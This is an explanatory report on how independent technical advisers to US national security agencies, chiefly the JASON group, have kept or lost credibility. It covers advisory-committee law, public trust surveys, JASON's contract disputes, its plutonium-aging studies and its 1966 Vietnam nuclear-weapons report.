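# How independent technical advisers to national security bodies kept or lost credibility

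## Who are these advisers, and whose trust do they need?

Independent technical advisers to national security bodies are scientists, engineers and other specialists that defense and intelligence agencies consult on questions their own officers cannot settle alone. Most have their main job elsewhere, often at a university. The United States formalized the practice early in the Cold War, when President Truman created a Scientific Advisory Committee inside the Office of Defense Mobilization in 1951. Every president since has kept some version of it, as *Public advocates, private advisors* (2024) recounts in a study of its modern form, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST).

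*Public advocates, private advisors* distinguishes two reasons for agencies to seek outside advisers. In an instrumental role, advisers supply analysis that the government lacks. In a symbolic role, they lend their prestige to a decision, sometimes one that officials have already made. Advisers need the agency's trust for their analysis to be useful and the public's trust for their endorsement to be useful.

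In this report, the sponsor is the agency that commissions and pays for the advice. Independence is the adviser's freedom to choose methods, reach conclusions and leave without the sponsor's permission. Candor means telling the sponsor what the adviser believes, including what the sponsor does not want to hear. Credibility means being believed by a given audience, so an adviser can be credible to one audience and not to another.

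### Five arrangements

Advisers reach security agencies by several routes. The most important differences are in who appoints them, who pays them and who controls what they write.

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who controls the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selecting standing group | The existing members | Agencies, through a contract with an outside organization | The agency that commissioned it |
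| Appointed federal advisory committee | The president or an agency head | The agency, though it may cover only expenses | The committee writes it; the public can read it unless an exemption applies |
| Contract researcher | The agency picks the contractor, which picks its staff | The agency | Whoever the contract names |
| Government testing body | The government, as employer | The government | The government |
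| Company employee advising part-time | The agency | The company, and sometimes the agency too | The agency, or the committee on which the employee sits |

A standing advisory group advises on many questions year after year, unlike a panel, which forms for one question and then disbands. JASON, the best-known group that chooses its own members, has 30 to 40 scientists, mostly professors, and a steering committee that decides who joins, according to SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, an archival catalogue entry.

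PCAST has a similar number of members, but the president appoints them, and the president's science adviser chairs or co-chairs the meetings. Members of such committees normally serve "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them, who can therefore dismiss them, under the federal regulations in *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (eCFR, 2025). But the regulations also require an agency to keep its own undue influence out of the committee's advice.

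A contract researcher follows a statement of work that the agency writes. The researcher's freedom to publish, or to change the question halfway through, depends on the terms, which vary a great deal. A government testing body is the extreme case, since its staff are employees. The current example is CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center (founded as the AI Safety Institute, renamed in 2025 and again in 2026, and now officially CAISSI). Such a body can be quite independent of the companies whose products it tests but much less independent of the officials above it.

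The company employee who advises part-time has the most obvious conflict of interest, meaning a financial or career stake that the advice could help or harm. ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, an overview by the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, explains that a committee member is likely to count as a "special government employee", with or without pay. Conflict-of-interest law and disclosure rules then apply, though the appointing official can waive a conflict if the need for that person outweighs it. But an agency can also appoint someone as the representative of a particular interest, and a representative does not count as a government employee. An engineer from an AI company could in principle be appointed in either role, with quite different duties.

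### Clearances, classification and review

Much of what a security agency wants advice about is classified. The law restricts classified information to people who hold a security clearance and have a "need to know", meaning that their task requires that particular information. A clearance is the government's decision, after a background check, that it may trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. Organizations need clearances too. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon’s Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition* reported that whoever wins the contract to run JASON must have a top secret facility clearance.

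Prepublication review is the sponsor's right to read, delay or cut a text before it is published. Its stated purpose is to catch secrets, but an adviser who accepts it gives the sponsor some control over the text. Readers of the published version cannot tell whether a missing paragraph contained a secret, such as a weapon's range, or an embarrassing conclusion.

Agencies can also withhold unclassified reports. The US Department of Agriculture commissioned an unclassified JASON study of ways to evaluate crop production, received it in 2016 and later refused a Freedom of Information Act request for it. The department's lawyers relied on a privilege that covers internal deliberation, as the Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported. JASON's members had chosen one another and written what they thought, but the department still decided whether to publish the report.

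### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) governs most committees of outside scientists that advise the executive branch. Congress passed it in 1972, after hearings on committees that industry dominated. In fiscal year 2014, the Act covered 825 committees with 68,179 members, which held 7,173 meetings at a cost of more than $334 million, according to congressional figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Committee Meetings Often Closed, and More from CRS* (2015). Only a small part of the committees' work is security advice.

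FACA requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". Each committee needs a public charter, which expires after two years unless someone renews it or a statute sets another term. A federal officer must attend every meeting and can adjourn it. The agency must let the public attend and submit written statements, keep detailed minutes and make the committee's records available. It must also announce each meeting at least seven days ahead. The notice period used to be 15 days. The General Services Administration's *Federal Management Regulation* (2025) rewrote the rules that December to fit the administration's deregulation orders, and described the change as streamlining.

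These duties are weaker than they sound. Gage pointed out in *The Federal Advisory Committee System* (1977) that the Act never defines balance. Agencies tended to consider members' geography, race and sex much more than who employed or funded them. An agency head can close a meeting on stated grounds, including national security. The rules generally don't apply at all to a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee, and PCAST does much of its drafting and arguing in working groups.

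Many of FACA's exemptions concern national security. Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, the act does not apply to committees that the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve sets up or uses, or to those of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence if the director finds that national security prevents compliance. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War) has no such exemption, so its appointed boards are ordinarily covered. The regulations also exempt groups made up wholly of federal employees, such as CAISI, and meetings where people give advice as individuals, such as when a company engineer briefs a general alone. The National Academies, the private institutions that Congress chartered to advise the government, follow their own, lighter rules.

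Panels assembled by contractors are also outside FACA, which covers a committee that an agency has "established or utilized" to get advice. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied those words to a food safety panel in *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990). The Food and Drug Administration had hired a federation of biomedical societies, which had assembled seven experts. A trade publication and two consumer groups argued that the panel should meet in public. The court followed a Supreme Court decision from the year before and read both verbs narrowly. An agency "establishes" a committee only if it forms the committee itself, and "utilizes" one only if its officials strictly manage it. The court ruled that the panel was not an advisory committee because the federation had proposed it, chosen its members and set its agenda, and would deliver the final report in its own name.

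An agency can have significant influence over an advisory panel without bringing it under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). In *Byrd v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1999), the D.C. Circuit considered a panel that had reviewed the agency's draft report on benzene and cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency paid a consulting firm to convene the panel. It sent the firm a list of 24 suitable scientists, from which the firm chose four of the six panelists, and kept the right of final approval. It also wrote the panel's questions. Daniel Byrd, a toxicologist who wanted to comment at the public meeting, asked three times for the panelists' preliminary notes but got them only in November, four months after the meeting. The court agreed that the delay had injured him but ruled that FACA did not apply, because the firm had selected the panel and because even "significant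 influence" by an agency does not amount to management and control.

Justice Department lawyers had seen the difficulty in the 1970s. Gage quotes their warning that if the mere existence of a contract settled the matter, agencies could easily avoid the Act. (By 1990 the department was in court arguing the Food and Drug Administration's side.)

JASON chooses its own members and works through a contractor, so it appears to fall outside FACA on the same reasoning. This makes some sense, because a group that the agency neither picks nor manages has less need of a law against the agency packing it. But the benzene panel shows that a group can pass the legal test with very little independence, and a group that passes does not have to hold open meetings, give the public minutes or include a balance of views. Of the five arrangements, only the appointed committee clearly falls under FACA.

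### Frank advice that nobody can check

The early history of PCAST shows how privacy can make advisers more candid but less credible to outsiders. Under President George H. W. Bush, the council held 11 closed plenary meetings in three years. *Public advocates, private advisors* argues that privacy lets members debate more frankly and can improve their recommendations. This seems right, because people will say "this program is failing" in a closed meeting when they would not say it to reporters. But outsiders could not check what the council discussed or recommended. Its seven reports came out only after a group of publishers sued, and all were released together in December 1992, a month before Bush left office. Readers could then judge the work, but it could hardly affect the administration that had asked for it.

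Privacy does not guarantee independence either. Bush's science adviser, D. Allan Bromley, circulated PCAST's draft reports to Cabinet members for comment before the council finished them. Their comments may have corrected errors or softened conclusions, but outsiders could not tell which.

In *Mr. President, What About...?*, a report on a 1980s meeting of past and present White House science advisers, Mervis wrote that the advice has to be confidential to be useful, but that the advisers' authority comes from public acceptance of their expertise. The panelists could not agree on a structure that would resolve this dilemma.

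### Three audiences

Credibility always means credibility to somebody. Jasanoff (2006) made the same point about openness in *Transparency in Public Science*. She argued that disclosure does little unless the information reaches people who can appraise and use it, so we should ask "transparency to whom". Her example is a federal inventory of toxic emissions, published for people living near industrial plants. They could not interpret the raw data until specialist organizations translated it for them.

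A security adviser needs the trust of the sponsor, fellow researchers and the public. The sponsor can read everything, including classified material, and compare the advice with what it already knows. It mostly cares whether the adviser is right and discreet. Fellow researchers are best able to judge the methods, but only if they can see them. They also judge the adviser as a colleague, by what work the adviser agreed to do and for whom. The public seldom reads the report, so it relies on outward signs such as who paid, who reviewed the work and whether other experts vouch for it.

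How an adviser deals with one audience therefore affects the trust of the others. If researchers play the same role for the public that specialist organizations played for the residents in Jasanoff's example, an adviser who loses researchers' trust is likely to lose much of the public's trust later. The discretion that pleases the sponsor also keeps researchers from seeing the adviser's work.

### Does the public care who pays?

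Ipsos questioned 5,281 UK adults between February and July 2025 for *Public Attitudes to Science* (2026), a repeated survey, and 65% agreed that the interests of funders often put scientists' independence at risk. *Britain's science paradox*, from the Science Museum Group, reports that 69% trusted government scientists to follow rules and regulations, while 48% trusted scientists in companies to do so. Six years earlier, the figures were 76% and 57%, but the survey has since moved from face-to-face interviews to mostly online ones, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Concern about independence had eased since earlier rounds, and adults aged 16 to 24 attached less importance to independence than average.

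The wording of the question probably matters a good deal, because people tend to agree with a statement when a pollster reads them one. Wellcome, a British research charity, reported in 2026 that over a third of Britons think funders' interests shape research agendas and conclusions in some way, which is far below 65%. Wellcome adds that this belief does not destroy trust by itself but damages it when something else goes wrong.

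In February 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,650 US adults about federal health agencies. Respondents had significantly more confidence in the agencies' career scientists than in their leaders, according to SSRS's *Americans More Confident in Career Scientists at U.S. Health Agencies Than Leaders*. On specific topics, they had more confidence in the big professional associations than in the agencies. People seem able to distinguish experts from their political superiors, at least on health.

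The most direct American figures on how funding affects trust are now old. The Pew Research Center (2019) asked adults what would change their trust in a research finding; according to Science & Enterprise, it surveyed 4,464 of them that January. Industry funding lowered trust for 58%. Federal funding made no difference to 48% and lowered trust for 28%, and most of the rest said it raised their trust. Only 9% of conservative Republicans said federal funding raised their trust. Industry funding lowered trust for 80% of people who scored high on science knowledge, compared with 30% of those who scored low.

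The Debrief's *Trust in Science* reported that, in a global survey, people with lower trust in science were more likely to believe that scientists concentrate too much on defense technology. This is a correlation, and distrust could as easily cause the belief as result from it. In the UK survey, 33% said that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, and 36% said the reverse. The Royal Institution's *What do the UK public really think about science?* infers from the survey that information alone does not build confidence in AI, because people want to know who controls it.

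These figures all come from the general public, not AI researchers, and none measures trust in scientists who advise defense or intelligence agencies. In Pew's data, better-informed people cared more about industry funding, which may hint that AI researchers would care more than most about who pays. This is weak evidence because it concerns industry money, and well-informed laypeople may not judge funding the way AI researchers would judge a colleague's Pentagon contract.

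Pew also asked what raises trust in research findings. In that survey, 57% said they trust a finding more when the researchers publish their data, and 52% when an independent committee has reviewed it. Researchers on a classified study cannot publish their data, but the study could still have an independent review, provided that the reviewers hold clearances and the sponsor lets them publish their conclusions.

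## How has JASON stayed independent of its sponsors?

Since 1960, JASON has supplied the government with professors who hold top secret clearances, examine secret programs and then go back to their universities. It has stayed independent mainly because its members choose one another, earn their living elsewhere and work for several agencies at once. It has much less control over what happens to its reports.

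### How the group works

During the alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik, a few physicists started JASON by listing the people they most wanted to work with and inviting them to a presentation in Washington. About 80 percent joined, all of them friends of the founders, according to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022). The Pentagon's research agency, now called the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), funded the group. Its roughly 20 members, mostly theorists, got together in January 1960 to advise on nuclear matters. Seven of the first members later won Nobel Prizes.

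Only JASON's own management can invite someone to join. Members stay as long as they like unless management asks them to leave (Finkbeiner, 2011, *JASON past, present, and future*). In 2002, members said the standards for joining were significant research, a tenured post at a research university and a willingness to give up much of every summer (Puzzanghera, 2002, *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers*). Because JASON chooses its own members, sponsors cannot fill it with people who will agree with them. But people tend to choose people like themselves. JASON began adding non-physicists only in the 1970s, after some bad feeling, and half its members were still physicists in 2011. About 10 percent of members were women in both 2002 and 2011. The tenure rule also shut out people from industry, though it seems to have loosened, since some members worked at private companies by 2019 (WAMC,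 *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*, a National Public Radio report).

Members have salaried jobs elsewhere, so one who annoys a sponsor risks a few weeks' pay rather than a career. JASON paid $850 a day in 2004, and Finkbeiner wrote that members could make ten times more consulting for industry. They also give up time for research and family. Some come for four days a week or skip a summer, and the group worries about its "sticking coefficient", meaning how regularly people attend. Members get little public credit. In 2019, only the chair and vice-chair publicly acknowledged belonging, according to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Outsiders can't check whether members have conflicts of interest without knowing who they are.

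JASON does its main work over about six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California. It works with a sponsor to narrow the sponsor's question until it is specific enough to answer. The members then work from first principles and write a technical report. They stay out of policy, and in 2011 they were also turning down social science questions about insurgents and terrorists. Keeping to technical matters lets JASON tell an agency that a weapon won't work, without taking a position on whether the country should want it. The weakness is that the sponsor helps write the question, and a narrow question can be worded so that the most disputed point is assumed.

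Nobody can send a secret report out for ordinary peer review, so the members have to criticize one another's work. Finkbeiner found that both sponsors and members thought much of JASON's value came from long arguments among people who had worked together for years. This is why part-time attendance bothers them. "It can't be done casually," one member told her. This internal criticism is a serious check, and probably a better one than many secret programs get from the small, isolated communities that run them. But the critics and the people they criticize belong to the same circle, and an error they all share could survive any amount of arguing.

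JASON has many sponsors, so it should be able to survive displeasing any one of them. In 2011, JASON took questions from five to ten agencies and had more requests than it could accept. The Department of Energy, the Pentagon's research office and the intelligence agencies together supplied about 60 percent of the questions, and a changing set of other sponsors supplied the rest.

All these sponsors depend on JASON's contractual home, the office whose contract pays for the group and lets other agencies commission it. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019), an article for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), quotes an official's explanation of the arrangement. The Pentagon has an open-ended contract with MITRE, the nonprofit corporation that manages JASON. All work is done under "task orders", in effect small contracts of their own, which agencies place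 under the main contract when they want studies. This saves each agency from negotiating separately, but they all lose access at once if the home office lets the main contract lapse.

The agency that commissions a JASON report owns it. This probably makes JASON's bluntness tolerable, since an agency director can hear that a favorite program is hopeless without anyone else hearing it. In a typical case that sponsors described to Finkbeiner, a director suspects that a technology doesn't work, but the agency's own advisory board is too polite to say so and recommends further research. The director then asks JASON. One sponsor compared this to "throwing raw meat to a lion". On JASON's advice, the Pentagon ended an army program for a rail gun, which fires projectiles along electrified rails. JASON had found that the gun could outshoot conventional artillery but that nobody could realistically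 make it small enough for a tank.

A director who dislikes a report's conclusions can also withhold it from the public, even if it is unclassified. In 2019, DARPA refused on appeal to release *Counterspace*, an unclassified JASON report from 2016. According to FAS, DARPA argued that the report was part of internal deliberation and contained information under arms export controls. The Agriculture Department had used the deliberation argument to withhold JASON's crop study. JASON does not formally track what becomes of its reports, so even its members often don't know what effect the reports had.

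### What sponsors did with the findings

JASON's most visible influence has been on nuclear testing. In 1995, it concluded that the United States could maintain its weapons without low-yield nuclear tests. Shortly afterward, President Clinton declared his support for a comprehensive test ban. Finkbeiner credits the study with allowing Clinton's administration to sign the treaty. Presidents also have diplomatic and political reasons for signing treaties, so we can't tell from the timing how much the study mattered. But anyone who wanted to keep small tests now had to argue against JASON, and could read at least some of its reasoning because the government declassified part of the report.

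Other unwelcome findings saved money. Peter Zimmerman, formerly a senior arms control adviser at the State Department, paid JASON $20,000 to look at a proposed "hafnium bomb", which its backers promised would have the power of a small atomic bomb in something the size of a hand grenade. JASON found fatal flaws, and Congress soon ended the program. In a letter that POGO quoted, Zimmerman put the saving at tens of millions of dollars or more. A JASON study also helped to defeat the George W. Bush administration's plan for a new warhead.

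JASON sometimes reaches conclusions that its sponsors welcome. In 1989, JASON and the Defense Science Board, whose members the Pentagon appoints, each reviewed Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to destroy ballistic missiles with small interceptors in orbit. JASON's sponsor, the missile defense program, told Congress that both groups had found no technical obstacle serious enough to stop the work, had suggested improvements and had recommended continuing. The system entered an approved development program in 1990, according to *Update 1989-90 Brilliant Pebbles Studies!* (2019) by High Frontier, a group that still promotes the system. An agency that owns the reports can announce the favorable ones and keep quiet about the rest, so the findings that outsiders hear about may be a skewed sample.

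JASON's finding on "Havana syndrome" came out late and in pieces. From 2016, American diplomats in Cuba described strange noises followed by pain, vertigo and difficulty concentrating, and many people suspected a microwave weapon. JASON finished a secret report for the State Department in November 2018. BuzzFeed News obtained it in 2021 through a Freedom of Information Act request and reported its finding that crickets had most likely made the noises.

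Several headlines went further and said that microwaves had not caused the illness. The Nation's *The Secrets of the So-Called “Havana Syndrome”* objected that 80 percent of the report's 98 pages were unreadable and that the rest did not support such claims. JASON's wording, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Declassified State Department report finds crickets and mass psychology to blame*, seems narrower. JASON ruled out radio and microwave weapons as the source of the noise, and wrote that the sounds "are not, by themselves, the cause of reported long-term harm". That leaves open the possibility that something silent injured the diplomats, as many of the injured believe. CBS News' *Havana Syndrome mystery continues* describes new evidence about who might be responsible. Scientists outside the government could not use JASON's report to settle the question because they could read only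 a fifth of it.

### DARPA tries to name members, 2002

Late in 2001, DARPA, which had funded much of JASON's work for 42 years, told the group to admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer from the Washington area. JASON decided that the three did not meet its standards and refused. DARPA pointed out that it supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and that other agencies' money also came through it. JASON still refused, and DARPA canceled its contract of $1.5 million a year.

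DARPA publicly gave a different reason. Its spokeswoman, Jan Walker, told Puzzanghera that JASON had been valuable for physics problems such as submarine detection but had chosen not to follow the agency into information technology. Members called this nonsense and said that nearly 40 percent of them had doctorates outside physics and that JASON had written ten reports on biology between 1997 and 2001.

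These figures don't fully rebut Walker, since biology is not computing and most members were still physicists. DARPA may well have needed more advice on computers, but it could have hired its own computing advisers or asked JASON to look for suitable professors. Instead, it insisted on three particular people. Several members said in Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002) that the agency wanted some control over their agenda. DARPA's director, Tony Tether, declined to comment, so nearly everything known about the demand comes from JASON's side.

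JASON had influential supporters. In March 2002, Representative Rush Holt wrote to committee leaders that letting the Pentagon choose members "would compromise the objectivity and independence of the group's advice". AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002) printed his letter in full. President Bush's science adviser, John Marburger, praised the group to the press. In a polite note, the Secretary of Defense's office asked the research and engineering office, which oversees DARPA, whether it made sense to keep JASON.

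JASON lost one sponsor in the dispute but kept its rule on membership. On May 10, the research office signed a $3.3 million contract with JASON that ran to the end of the year, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). The summer session went ahead with about 15 studies, though the dispute had delayed some research on counterterrorism.

Finkbeiner concluded that a government wanting honest advice needs an adviser "independent enough to divorce you". But JASON could break with its sponsor only because other agencies wanted its work and a more senior office in the same department would take the contract. A group with one customer would have had to accept the three members or close.

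### The Pentagon drops the contract, 2019

The research and engineering office, which had rescued JASON in 2002, ended the arrangement in 2019. The five-year contract was due to expire on March 31. The Pentagon had begun an ordinary competition for the next contract in November 2018 and planned to announce the winner in mid-March. Instead, on March 28, it wrote to MITRE to cancel the competition.

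Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019) reported the Pentagon's stated reason, which was that its research office now needed only one study, so a new open-ended contract "does not make economic sense at this time". Pentagon spokeswoman Heather Babb told Defense News that the department remained committed to independent technical advice and wanted full value from every taxpayer dollar. She added that it might still hire JASON for single studies, perhaps one on electronic warfare.

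The economic argument is hard to accept as it stands. JASON cost about $7 million a year when the defense budget was about $700 billion, and other agencies were ordering studies through the same contract. A person familiar with the program told Defense One that JASON was set up for 10 to 15 studies a year and could not run on one. The letter addressed the research office's own needs but not what the other agencies would lose.

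Aftergood suspected that the Pentagon had grown tired of criticism. JASON's members "were offering the opposite of cheerleading", he said in WAMC's report. His suspicion is plausible but unproven, and the official who explained the contract to him did not know why the Pentagon had canceled it. Some people doubted that JASON was worth saving. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon and National Security Council official, wanted to know who had used its studies and whether policymakers could understand them. A former intelligence official told Defense News that he or she had come across only one JASON study in more than a decade, and that its findings "didn't really represent reality". JASON could not easily rebut such doubts, because it did not track its results and its sponsors kept most of the reports.

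On April 25, a few days before JASON's money ran out, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced that it would take over the contract. NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had three JASON studies in progress or planned, on cybersecurity, the detection of nuclear explosions and the aging of plutonium. It said that a gap in the contract could harm studies that it and other agencies needed. The $5 million deal began in June, and NNSA later extended it for up to a year while the Pentagon worked to restore the old arrangement, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*.

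On May 3, members of Congress from both parties and both houses wrote to the Acting Secretary of Defense asking him to help find JASON a long-term home. In December, Congress used the annual defense authorization act to require the Pentagon to make an arrangement with JASON for national security studies. In Congress' *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790* (2019), lawmakers said they expected one agreement that could cover many studies and that other federal agencies could use. They also expected the contract to move from the research and engineering office to the Pentagon's acquisition and sustainment office.

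The Pentagon then requested no money for JASON in the following year's budget. The House added $3 million for overhead, as FAS reported in December 2020. Congress could order the department to keep a contract with JASON, but officials who didn't want its advice could still stop asking it questions.

### Who holds and pays for the contract in 2026?

JASON again works under a Pentagon contract, and MITRE still manages the group. MITRE won the current contract in early 2021 as the only bidder. The contract was worth up to about $47 million over five and a half years and was meant to support the acquisition and sustainment office, according to the award notice in Defense Daily. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, lists the research and engineering office instead. The two offices were one until 2018, and the contract's funding code still uses the old joint name, so it is unclear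 which office is now in charge.

The Pentagon pays for the program's management, and agencies that want studies pay for them through their own task orders. GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026) records that the Pentagon raised the contract's spending limit in March 2026. The latest management order is worth up to $7.0 million and runs through February 2027, according to HigherGov (2026).

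The main contract is less secure. The Pentagon extended the deadline for ordering studies under it from March to August 27, 2026, and in May began looking for an organization to manage the program after that. It planned to consider only federally funded research centers and university-affiliated ones, because of "the need for unbiased research", according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a successor contract. Unless it extended the old contract again, agencies have been unable to order new studies under that contract since late August.

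### Is the plutonium wearing out?

JASON's studies of plutonium show most of these strengths and weaknesses. A "pit" is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon, a sphere or shell that conventional explosives compress to start the chain reaction. In a hydrogen bomb, the pit is part of the first stage, the primary, whose energy sets off the second. If the primary is too weak, the second stage fails completely, according to FAS's *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*. Plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal. A pit reaches the end of its life when this damage uses up too much of the weapon's safety margin, which happens at a different age for each type of weapon.

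NNSA plans to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos in New Mexico and 50 a year at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, at an expected cost of more than $30 billion. If the existing pits will last for many decades, their age is a poor reason to rush production of new ones.

In 2006, JASON concluded that "most primary types have credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years". Opponents of new pit factories have cited this finding ever since. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, discusses it alongside the two findings that followed.

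A Senate committee later asked for a new JASON assessment. The request was too broad for one summer, so NNSA, JASON and the committee's staff agreed that JASON would write a short letter first and do a full study only if it seemed necessary. JASON's letter of November 2019 is just over two pages long, with the formal findings in a secret appendix. JASON wrote that current assessments "do not indicate any impending issues for the stockpile". It added that the computer models might not be valid for very old pits and that the weapons laboratories had given aging research too little priority. It urged the government to re-establish pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible", alongside more research, because new factories would take so long to build that, even in the best case, some pits would be 80 years old by the time they were replaced.

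When NNSA sent JASON's letter to Congress, it agreed with the recommendations and described its plan for at least 80 pits a year (NNSA 2020). Defense Daily's *JASONs Endorse Fast Start to New Plutonium Pit Complex* reported the letter as support for building at once. JASON had asked for speed, but the public part of its letter contains no annual number of pits and no opinion on the two sites. NNSA had also adopted its plan in 2018, before JASON wrote the letter.

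NNSA's wording of the question also mattered, because it assumed that manufacturing would restart. NNSA asked JASON what else would be prudent "in addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability". NNSA also held JASON's contract at the time and had saved the group from closure seven months earlier. Nothing suggests that this influenced the letter. JASON criticized the laboratories' research in it, and the case for hedging against uncertainty is reasonable. But outsiders could not rule out a favor, because the findings were in the secret appendix.

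Congress ordered another study in a spending act for fiscal year 2024, and JASON finished it in March 2026. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes NNSA's pit program, requested the unclassified summary. In July, NNSA sent the group a copy of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) with the whole text blacked out under the exemption for internal deliberation. The summaries of the two earlier studies had been public. In the group's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), senior scientist Dylan Spaulding asked whether the agency was suppressing analysis that went against its program. He argued that NNSA should have wanted to publish the study if it supported the agency.

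NNSA released the summary on August 7, and it offered support to both sides. JASON found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the problems seen so far "do not call into question present weapons performance", but also that some effects of aging had begun to appear after 2010. It called for experiments on plutonium that stop short of a nuclear explosion, by 2030 if possible and by 2035 at the latest. In the same sentence, it recommended establishing pit production capabilities that "may be needed to provide options" if aging becomes a problem, which is much more cautious wording than "as expeditiously as possible".

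Opponents quoted the first finding. Jay Coghlan of Nuclear Watch New Mexico said the "plutonium aging excuse doesn't really hold water", according to Fretwell (2026), in *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans*. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) put the main finding in its headline. In Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), Spaulding said JASON had found that aging "doesn't pose a risk to the integrity of the existing U.S. stockpile". JASON's finding was about present performance, and JASON wanted further experiments because it could not yet predict future performance reliably. Spaulding also left out the recommendation on production. Fretwell reported both the finding and the recommendation, and noted that NNSA read the summary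 differently from its critics.

The critics have the stronger argument about urgency. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, pointed out that slow aging is consistent with the earlier assessments and hard to reconcile with NNSA's push to speed up production. But the summary doesn't support abandoning production, and it can't establish how many pits the country needs. That also depends on how many weapons the country wants to keep and whether it wants new designs, which are policy questions that JASON avoids.

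NNSA still withholds the full report. Some of it has to stay secret, since the safety margins of particular warheads would interest an enemy. But outside physicists cannot see how JASON settled on the word "slowly", which weapon types have the least margin or how much disagreement there was. JASON also warned that some statistical analyses of old data were "difficult, and risky" and needed rigorous external review, but readers of the summary can't tell which analyses it meant or whether NNSA relies on them. Nor can they tell whether the 2006 estimate of more than 100 years still stands, because the summary gives no lifetimes in years. JASON cannot publish the answer itself because the report belongs to NNSA.

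## Why did Vietnam cost JASON the trust of other scientists?

In the summer of 1966, JASON worked on three projects about the Vietnam War. Some members studied whether the American bombing of North Vietnam was working, and four began a secret report against using nuclear weapons. A larger group designed a barrier of mines, listening devices and cluster bombs to keep North Vietnamese soldiers and supplies out of the South. The Pentagon built a version of the barrier, and by 1972 protesters at European physics meetings were calling JASON's members war criminals. The nuclear report did not become public until 2003, so the four could not show their accusers what they had written.

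### The report against nuclear weapons

At a party in the spring of 1966, the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior officer close to President Johnson suggest that American forces "toss in a nuke from time to time". Dyson (2003) wrote in *What is JASON?* that he could not tell whether the man was joking. In a 1998 Web of Stories interview, *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, he named the speaker as Maxwell Taylor, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who was advising Johnson.

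More than one remark probably prompted the study. The physicist Steven Weinberg remembered a rumor that somebody in the Pentagon or the White House was pushing for nuclear weapons. Seymour Deitchman worked with JASON that summer for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), the nonprofit that then managed the group. In *An Insider's Account*, he recalled officers saying that "a few nukes" would close the Mu Gia Pass, through which much of the North's traffic crossed into Laos.

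Dyson and Weinberg wrote *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (1967) with Robert Gomer and Courtenay Wright, both of the University of Chicago. The four spent a combined three months on the report and called almost all their conclusions tentative. They considered only strikes on military targets in the war zone.

The JASON scientists found that the main difficulty in using nuclear weapons was locating the enemy. In the army's war games, each nuclear strike caused about 100 enemy casualties, but only because the enemy fought in large formations. The real enemy moved in small groups under trees. In one exercise, the crew of an observation plane flew over targets including a tank company and a missile site eight times and spotted nothing. Nuclear weapons could block forest trails by knocking down trees, but "a tree can only be blown down once", and the scientists guessed that 50,000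 men could reopen many of the trails in a month or two. Against the North's supply lines, one nuclear weapon would replace about 12 ordinary bombing flights, so an all-nuclear campaign would need about 3,000 weapons a year.

American forces made much better targets. They were crowded into 14 bases, and about 100 small nuclear weapons, delivered together, could practically destroy their ability to fight. The authors thought it more likely that the guerrillas would manage only a few strikes, since the known Soviet weapons were heavy and porters would have to carry them south on foot for months. (Dyson's memory later sharpened this. In 1998 he said that the United States would have lost a nuclear war in Vietnam "in a couple of weeks", which is a good deal more confident than the report.)

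In a short section on politics, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* predicted that almost every ally would condemn a nuclear strike, and warned that Japan might abandon its treaty obligations and that insurgents everywhere would try to get such weapons. It judged that the political effects would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic" (quoted in Nautilus Institute, *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*).

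The report made no moral arguments, although moral concerns were the reason for writing it. Gomer said in his *What is JASON?* statement that the authors wanted to show that using nuclear weapons would be "immoral folly" but knew that this argument would "cut little ice" with the people in power. Weinberg added in a *What is JASON?* commentary that ethical arguments would have cast doubt on the authors' impartiality, and that officials would have thought themselves just as able to make ethical judgments.

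Weinberg then admitted that, although the analysis was honest, its conclusions were much what the authors had expected, and that he would not have helped to write the report if he had expected different ones. The military argument could still be right, and an officer could check it against the same war games. But while the report was candid about the military facts, it left out the authors' motives. The sponsor could not learn from it that at least one author would not have taken part if he had thought that nuclear weapons might work.

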